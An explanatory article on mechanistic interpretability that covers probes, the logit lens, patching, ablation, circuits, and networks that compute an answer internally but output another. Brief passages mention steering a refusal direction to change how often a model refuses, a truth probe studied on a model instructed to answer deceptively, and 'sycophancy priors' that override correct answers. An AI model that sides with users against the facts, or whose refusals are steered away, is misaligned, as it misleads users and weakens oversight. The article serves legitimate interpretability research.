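# Late-layer priors and the gap between algorithmic structure and output behaviour in neural networks

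## What it means for a network to contain an algorithm and to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies how the computations inside trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose how a network is trained but do not write the rules it learns, so interpretability researchers try to recover those rules from the finished network. Sometimes they find only a collection of rules of thumb, but in other cases they find an algorithm, a procedure in which one step uses the result of another. Researchers have described learned algorithms for modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face), planning in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and look-ahead in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, whose network computes its current move partly from representations of later moves.

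*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) describes cases in which the chess network Leela contains an algorithm for finding the right answer but its output does not follow that algorithm. In one position with a forced mate in two, the queen sacrifice that starts the mate has a probability of 88.3% after thirteen of the network's fifteen layers, but 5.8% in the final output, where a quiet queen move is more probable. Judging such a case requires some knowledge of how this kind of network gets from input to output, and of what researchers' instruments measure along the way.

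### From input to output

Leela and most present-day language models are transformers, which work on a set of positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In Leela, each of the 64 squares of the board is a position. A transformer gives each position a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

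Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which computes how much weight a position gives to the others and passes it a weighted mixture of their information. In a language model that writes text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, while in Leela any square can draw on any other. The feed-forward sublayer, which many papers call an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position separately.

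Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + FeedForward(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, known as the residual stream. At any depth, the stream equals the input vector plus every update the layers so far have added. A result from an early layer therefore stays available to all later layers. A late layer has no operation for deleting it, but can add a vector that points the opposite way.

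At the end an output stage turns the stream into one raw score, a logit, for each possible output: each token of the vocabulary in a language model, each legal move in Leela. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

When there are only two possible outputs, the difference between their logits determines their probabilities, because it equals the log-odds of the first output, ln(p/(1−p)). Log-odds are a convenient scale for comparing changes to logits. Adding 1 to an output's logit always adds 1 to its log-odds, but it can raise the output's probability from 50% to 73% or from 1% to 2.7%, depending on the starting probability.

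Since the stream is a sum, researchers can also split a logit into contributions from different parts of the network. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes the simplest case, a transformer with only attention sublayers, in which the stream is a linear combination of the input vector and the outputs of the heads, and the output stage projects it onto one direction per token. Full-size networks also have normalisation steps that rescale the stream, which complicates the split. According to Barez and colleagues, for a fixed input such a step mostly reweights the contributions, so the split still holds approximately. The approximation is looser for Leela, which normalises the stream after every sublayer.

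### What the tools measure

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. Lincroft and colleagues divide interpretability techniques into observational ones, which show what the network represents without changing its activations, and interventional ones, which change an activation to show what the network uses.

A probe is observational. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. In the linear case it has the form

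ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. To find out whether a chess network represents a later move of the winning line, a researcher can collect activations from many positions, label each with the right later move, train the probe on some of the positions and test it on the others. High accuracy means that the information is there to read out at that place in the network. It does not mean that anything further along makes use of it. As Barez and colleagues note, a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation touches.

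The logit lens needs no training, because it borrows the network's own output stage. Researchers take the stream after a middle layer ℓ and apply the unembedding matrix W_U, the matrix that normally turns the final stream into logits:

logits(ℓ) = W_U · h(ℓ)

The result is an estimate of what the network would answer if it stopped at that layer. Sandmann and colleagues describe the lens equivalently as setting the contributions of all later sublayers to zero. Reading the layers in order shows how the answer changes. At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy graduate students, one participant gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" high, but the final layer's answer was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". A single prompt cannot support a general claim, but this one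 illustrates the kind of change the lens can reveal. The lens can misrepresent a layer whose activations are not yet in the format that the output stage requires.

Activation patching is an intervention that moves an activation from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter records the activations from both runs, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward Paris, that activation was sufficient to produce the Eiffel Tower answer in the new setting. If the output stays at Rome, the information that distinguishes the two prompts was elsewhere. Researchers also patch in the other direction. *How Much Do Circuits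 Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding important components, in which researchers patch an activation from a slightly altered input into the run on the original input and measure the component's importance by how much this damages the original behaviour.

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero and sometimes by replacing it with its average value, and measure how the output changes. They ablate single attention heads and whole circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out some computation.

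Removing almost any sizeable part of a network does some harm, so a drop in accuracy after ablation is easy to over-interpret. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type, using five language models and six tasks that ranged from addition to multiple-choice knowledge questions. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set. But ablating a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another. It was small largely because the circuits shared most of their feed-forward sublayers. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. So a drop after ablation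 shows that the network needed those components, but not that they implement the algorithm a researcher has in mind.

When an ablation does not change the network's behaviour, the network may still have been using the ablated information, because another pathway can carry the same information.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the network runs:

h̃ = h + α·v

The number α sets the strength of the push. A common way to find v is to take the average activations over inputs that produce a behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that do not. For example, subtracting the average for prompts that a language model answers from the average for prompts that it refuses gives a direction that makes refusal more or less likely. Steering tests whether behaviour responds to a push in that direction. Barez and colleagues count success as evidence of causal influence but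 not as an explanation of the mechanism, since the push can alter several features at once or work through a pathway that has little to do with how the network normally produces the behaviour.

### Present, active, decisive

People can mean much stronger or weaker things when they say that a network contains an algorithm, and the tools do not all support the same claim.

An algorithm is **present** if researchers can read its results from the activations. Probes and the logit lens provide evidence of this. An algorithm is **active** if removing it changes the output probabilities, which ablation and patching can test. It is **decisive** on a given input if it determines which output wins. To show that, an experimenter has to remove the algorithm and check whether the top answer in the whole network's final output changes, since a change in probability alone is not enough. Steering can also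 provide evidence that a competing tendency had been outweighing the algorithm, if weakening that tendency brings the algorithm's answer to the top.

A made-up network with two possible answers, one correct and one a default, illustrates the difference between containing an algorithm and following it. The algorithm adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit, and the early layers add 1.0 to the default's. A late layer then subtracts 1.5 from the correct answer's logit and adds 0.5 to the default's.

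| Stage | Logit, correct answer | Logit, default | Probabilities | Log-odds of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the late layer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% to 27% | +1 |
| Final output | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% to 73% | −1 |
| Final output, algorithm removed | −1.5 | 1.5 | 5% to 95% | −3 |

The logit lens, applied just before the late layer, would show the correct answer ranked first, so the algorithm is present. Removing the algorithm cuts the correct answer's probability from 27% to about 5%, so it is active. But the default answer is the most likely output with or without the algorithm, so the algorithm is not decisive. An override is a late change like this one, which replaces an answer that earlier layers favoured.

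The outcome depends on the rest of the network as much as on the algorithm. Without the late layer, removing the algorithm lowers the probability of the correct answer from 73% to 27%. This is the same change of 2 in log-odds as before, but here it changes which answer ranks first. With the late layer in place, the algorithm would have to contribute more than 3.0 in log-odds for the correct answer to rank first. Reporting only the size of an ablation's effect, without the final ranking, does not distinguish these situations.

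The arithmetic holds the late layer's update fixed, but a real network would not. A late layer computes its update from the residual stream, so removing the algorithm's contribution from the stream may change the update too. Researchers therefore have to run the ablated network rather than just subtract the algorithm's contribution.

Two standard criteria for circuits resemble these definitions. Barez and colleagues call a circuit *necessary* if removing it degrades the behaviour, and *sufficient* if it reproduces the behaviour when activations from an altered input replace everything outside it. Being necessary is close to being active, but a circuit can be sufficient without being decisive. In the made-up network, a sufficiency test would treat the late layer as outside the circuit and replace its contribution. If the replacement lacked the push toward the default, the correct answer would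 come out ahead and the circuit would pass, even though the intact network answers wrongly. Real circuits seldom meet the criteria cleanly. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

Correct outputs can also make a network seem to follow an algorithm when it does not. On inputs where the default happens to be the right answer, the network would answer correctly with or without the algorithm, so a high score does not show that the algorithm affects the output. The informative inputs are those on which the algorithm and the default give different answers.

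### Priors, prompts and the word "safety"

The example leaves open why a late layer would push against a correct answer. For Leela, Sandmann and colleagues propose that the push comes from a prior, meaning a learned tendency toward outputs that are usually right on the training data, whatever the case at hand. They argue that essentially every model trained today acquires such tendencies. Training lowers the average error over a large body of examples, and the same parameters have to serve all of them. A reluctance to give up the queen lowers the average error in chess, because most queen sacrifices are blunders, and it will still do so if it spoils the occasional position in which the sacrifice forces mate. (In work on game-playing programs "prior" also has a more technical sense: the move probabilities that a network supplies to guide a search.)

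Sandmann and colleagues mention two related findings from language models. In one, the model follows worked examples in the prompt that have wrong answers. In the other, it sides with an opinion the user has expressed, which they attribute to "sycophancy priors". In both cases, as in the chess network, a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but is overridden in later ones.

The source of the push differs, however. A prior is part of the trained parameters and is present whatever the prompt contains, whereas deleting the wrong worked examples from the prompt removes their effect. Sycophancy lies between the two, because a model acquires the tendency to agree in training, but the answer this tendency favours depends on what the user wrote. The logits alone do not distinguish these cases, since −1.5 and +0.5 could come from a prior or from a misleading prompt. Running the question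 again without the suspect text helps to distinguish them. This check is not available in the chess case, because Leela's input is a position and contains nobody's opinion about the best move.

In the chess work, a "safety prior" is a preference for cautious moves that protect the player's own position. Sandmann and colleagues measure it through quantities such as the safety of the player's king and the opponent's threats. It is unrelated to the safety training that teaches language models to refuse dangerous requests.

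## Why information that can be read out need not be used

A probe can recover information perfectly from a network whose output never depends on that information. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove this with a small example in which a network represents each input by two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and outputs the sign of Z. A probe can recover M exactly by copying it, but changing M alone never changes the output.

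Su and Zhang distinguish three properties. A representation *encodes* M if the two share any statistical information. A family of readouts, such as the linear probes, *decodes* M if at least one member predicts M with an error below some chosen limit. A classifier f *uses* M if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs:

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for some m₁ and m₂

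Here O is the input, and do(M = m) means that an experimenter sets M to m instead of waiting for inputs where M has that value.

A representation can also contain information about a quantity that no probe can use to predict it. Let M be drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the representation holds only M². This fixes the size of M but leaves either sign equally likely, so no readout can do better than guessing zero every time, which is also the best guess without access to the network. A failed probe therefore does not show that a representation contains nothing about M. The experiment may also have been too small. In Su and Zhang's own study of a benchmark for judging drones' intentions from video, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so an observed correlation of 0.08 was weak evidence either way.

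Their definition of use applies to the classifier as a whole. A network might depend on M through one copy and ignore another, and a researcher's probe might read the ignored copy. To learn whether the network uses the copy that the probe reads, the researcher has to change that copy and run the rest of the network.

A system can carry information it does not use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Its brain may hold detailed information about the texture of the walls, in a form that a linear probe could read, even though the texture does not help it find food. Useful information can also be hard to read out. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which matters for many tasks, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout can recover it.

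### Early controls on probing

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has memorised. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have computed them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. If it does almost as well on the random labels as on real grammatical categories, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. The control does not settle how complex a probe should be. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, researchers on probing never resolved that question.

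Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that probes can recover linguistic properties that a model's training task does not require, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Hu and colleagues also cite a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

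Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information that a probe had identified and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much the behaviour depended on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, note that later work required the removal to be complete and to spare unrelated information. Otherwise, behaviour may stay the same because some of the property survived, or change because the removal damaged something else.

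### Counting shapes in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching at each layer of the same network. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and gives each patch a position, much as a language model does with tokens. An extra position, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, which the output stage uses to produce the answer. They fine-tuned a standard 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images, with 100 images for each count from 1 to 10. The model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

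The basic experiment uses an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B removed. The network outputs 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. Patching B's activation into the one-object run in the early layers changes the output to 2, as expected, since the patch in effect adds an object.

The middle layers behave less predictably. A appears in both images, so swapping A's activation for A's activation from the other run adds nothing to the scene. Yet it changes the answer from 1 to 2, and the opposite swap changes it from 2 to 1. By this depth, A's position must hold something about the total. Linear probes trained to read the count give a very different picture of where it matters:

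| Position | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Objects | Final | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang tried patching on 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern. In one pair, the first image held a rectangle and three squares, and the second held only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's activation into the second run raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6–8 (counting from 0), but left it at 1 at layers 9–11. Patching in one or two of the squares as well never produced the full count of 4. The middle-layer positions push the answer upward without carrying the exact number, which fits the weak probe results.

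The "no" entry in the table for object positions is better supported than the one for CLS in the middle layers. After the last layer, the architecture alone explains the object-position result, since the output stage reads only CLS and no attention step remains to move information there. The failures at layers 9 and 10 are more informative, because information could still have reached CLS. The middle-layer CLS result is ambiguous because later layers keep adding information from the object positions, which still come from the unpatched image, and this could outweigh the patched count. Huang and Chang suggest something similar, though they call their account preliminary. The network may well use the count in CLS during a normal run, even if replacing it there does not change the answer. The experiments also cover only one trained network and very simple images, and a more flexible probe might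 have read more from the middle layers.

### Which parts of a probe matter to the model

A probe direction can affect a model's answers without all of its parts doing so. Tiwari and colleagues separated the parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features on any one input. A linear probe with weights w then splits in the same way:

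w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ·(w·dᵢ)

The dot product w·dᵢ measures how much the probe's output changes for each unit of feature i. It depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, not on whether the feature is ever active.

Tiwari and colleagues used a probe for truth at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a dictionary of 16,384 features. The prompts told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ and, separately, by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature. The two top-16 lists shared two features. The top-200 lists shared 22, well above the two or three expected by chance but still a small minority.

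They then subtracted 16 features at a time from the residual stream and let the model finish its computation. The "shared" features below rank high on both lists. The "activation-aware" features contribute most to the probe's output when the ranking counts both their alignment and their actual activity.

| Features removed | Answers that flip | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
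| Activation-aware | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output over three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. It was also the larger intervention, shortening the residual-stream vector by 13.9% on average, against 5.7% for the shared set. Still, the success of the activation-aware set shows that a probe can help researchers find features that matter, as long as they do not rely on its weights alone.

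Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers and left the other 81.9% unchanged, so the direction has a causal effect, but only on a minority of answers. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" only 4 times, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The intervention removed support for "True" rather than making the model honest. These results come mainly from one model and one layer, and later layers may have had other sources of the same information.

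### Why a working circuit need not be the only one

Finding a sufficient circuit does not show that it is the only one, or that the full network gets its answer that way.

A system can compute the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, in different ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so we can distinguish them only by their intermediate steps.

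Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether looking at the intermediate steps is enough. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 circuits computed XOR without error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, meaning ways to assign logic gates to the neurons that matched their activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose states responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for both algorithms.

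The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network in the experiment had exactly one interpretation. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, but only up to about four gates.

These results rest on strong simplifications. Méloux and colleagues considered only binary variables and logic gates, and XOR has only four noise-free inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. The drop under multi-gate training gives some reason to expect that richer behaviour would rule out more candidates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why.

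There is a theoretical reason to doubt that it vanishes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper on circuits in language models, proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The proof is essentially a counting argument. A large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output vector. If the winning answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference in that vector does not change the answer.

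Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a small test on actual language models. He used questions that take two steps to answer, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asks only for the first step, in this case Simba. Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each reverse the ranking on their own. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, but he chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some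 of the data.

Non-uniqueness can mean that the network contains several routes to the same answer, as Yavuz's separate subsets suggest, or that one computation fits several descriptions. The first possibility directly affects whether an algorithm is decisive, because another route can keep the answer ranked first after an experimenter removes the algorithm. The second may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and predict the same results. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but not for identifying which algorithm it runs. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in the experiments.

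### When almost any algorithm fits

Researchers who start from a candidate algorithm need a standard for saying that a network implements it. Many use causal abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to respond alike to corresponding interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

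L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its state should give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

One of their examples is a network that takes four numbers and decides whether "x₁ equals x₂" has the same truth value as "x₃ equals x₄". Two of its hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both neurons output zero, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The algorithm's variable "x₁ equals x₂" therefore corresponds to whether the two neurons have the same value. To test this, an experimenter copies both activations from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.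 The share of these swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

In a large network the translation is rarely so obvious, so researchers train an *alignment map* to find it. The map re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and the experimenter swaps some of those coordinates between runs. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it:

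- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so that no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the activations always identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. The third guarantees that after each swap, some activation vector produces the output the algorithm requires. The map can send the swapped state to that vector, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

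The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. Of the language models tested, only the two largest learned to do this. Yet Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to align an algorithm for the task almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the alignment matched the models' actual ability more closely.

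The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. They also acknowledge that some real networks may violate the second or third assumption. Geiger and colleagues link the general worry to an older philosophical debate, in which "triviality arguments" persuaded many that a mapping between physical and computational states is not enough to establish computation. They hold that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction.

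Restricting researchers to linear maps helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) presents cases in which linear maps link causally unrelated features into a spurious pathway that imitates the variable researchers were looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural. The logit lens avoids this particular problem because it has no parameters to fit.

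### What a claim of use has to show

An accurate probe and a change after ablation are not enough to show that a network uses some information. The probe should also beat a control trained on random labels, and any trained map should fail on a randomly initialised network and succeed on new kinds of input. The experimenter should then change the information where the probe reads it, run the rest of the network, and compare the effect with that of an equally large random intervention.

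Yavuz shows that this last comparison can still mislead. In a separate experiment, he set 12 selected neurons to zero while a small language model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing, and the effect carried over to new questions. But when he replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about which city was right. The network needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, which zeroing removed. Showing that a network uses particular information therefore also requires swapping in activations that differ only in that information.

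The experimenter should predict the effects of the swap before running it. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and recommend predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. They also warn that later components can partly compensate for an ablation, by an amount that varies between inputs, so a small effect may understate what the component normally contributes.

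An algorithm that passes all of these tests is active. Whether it is decisive also depends on how far ahead its answer is. With two possible answers, let m be the final logit of the algorithm's answer minus the logit of its rival, and let Δ be the amount by which m falls when the experimenter removes the algorithm. The algorithm is active if Δ is not zero. It decides the outcome in favour of its answer only if

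0 < m < Δ

The made-up network with the late layer fails this condition because m is −1 and Δ is 2. If m were 5, the answer would win with or without the algorithm.

An average over many inputs can hide all of these cases. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ablation and patching support claims about an intervention's average effect over a set of prompts, but that a claim about what would have happened on one particular input needs stronger evidence. Some of that evidence is unusually easy to collect in neural networks, because an experimenter can rerun the same input with the algorithm removed.

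## Algorithms traced to the output: modular addition, Sokoban and chess

The tightest links between an algorithm and a network's output come from networks small enough to reverse-engineer almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all of the others correctly, so it must have learned more than a list of answers.

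### Addition as rotation

The network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number n as a point on a circle at the angle w·n, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, as modular addition requires. Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

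cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The network scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A clock face gives a small example, since 9 + 5 = 2 when numbers wrap around at 12. With frequency 1, each hour is worth 30°, so 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5. The first two identities give

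cos(w(a+b)) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(w(a+b)) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the clock. So 2 scores 1, only narrowly ahead of its neighbours 1 and 3, which score 0.87. Adding a second frequency widens the lead. With frequency 5, each hour spans 150°, so neighbouring numbers land far apart.

| Candidate answer | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 5 | Total |
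|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits.

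Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network has only one layer, so no later layer could compensate for these removals. The algorithm therefore determines the output on nearly every input.

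### The algorithm forms before the answers improve

It was not decisive throughout training. Networks trained on this task show *grokking*, in which accuracy on the training examples reaches 100% early but accuracy on new examples stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. Here it rose after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. From accuracy alone, the network would seem to have learned to add at that point.

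Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for the algorithm earlier in training. Their *restricted loss* keeps only the parts of the logits that belong to the five frequencies, plus a constant, so it measures how well the algorithm would do on its own. Their *excluded loss*, computed on the training pairs, removes only those frequencies, so it measures how well the network can do from memory.

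| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At first, removing the five frequencies doesn't hurt the network's performance on the training pairs, because it has memorised the answers. During circuit formation, removing them hurts performance more and more, even on pairs the network had already memorised. The algorithm is active by then, but the network still gets most new pairs wrong.

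*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of how networks learn related mathematical operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution. On a training pair, the memorising components push toward the right answer. On a new pair, they have memorised no answer but still add to the logits, and their contribution can outweigh the algorithm's. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removes these components. The algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so once it works well, the memorising components no longer help enough on the training pairs to offset the decay. The networks did not grok this task without weight decay or some other regularisation, and there was no delay when they had enough training data.

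The memorised answers may not explain the whole delay. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the algorithm was still improving when test accuracy jumped. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually derive measures like the restricted loss from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Computing the restricted loss at epoch 5,000, for example, requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using.

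*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops the idea that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. According to Barez and colleagues, this account correctly predicted two further effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising when training continues on a smaller dataset. In "semi-grokking", a network reaches only partial accuracy on new examples.

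In modular addition, training removed the mechanism that competed with the algorithm because that mechanism had stopped being useful. But the prior that Sandmann and colleagues propose for Leela would keep lowering the average error, so there is no reason to expect longer training to remove it.

### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

Larger networks do not necessarily do arithmetic this way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models that had learned arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the circuit of components that mattered for the answer. When they replaced all activations outside this circuit with averages, the models kept 96% of their performance, on a scale where 0% is performance with the circuit replaced too and 100%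 is the intact model's performance.

Feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the model did most of the computation, and only about 200 neurons in each layer were needed. In Llama3-8B, individual neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a pattern in just one of the two operands, and often passed information to later layers instead of raising an answer's logit directly.

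No such neuron needs to work out the answer itself. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers ending in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The criterion was fairly loose, since it required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and those that fitted the rule. The researchers had also chosen the types after looking at the neurons' activity.

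Earlier work had found that language models fine-tuned on addition have wave-like number representations similar to those in the modular-addition network. Nikankin and colleagues regard these as one part of a more complex mechanism. They also found that heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic earlier in training, so the heuristics had apparently not replaced a more general algorithm.

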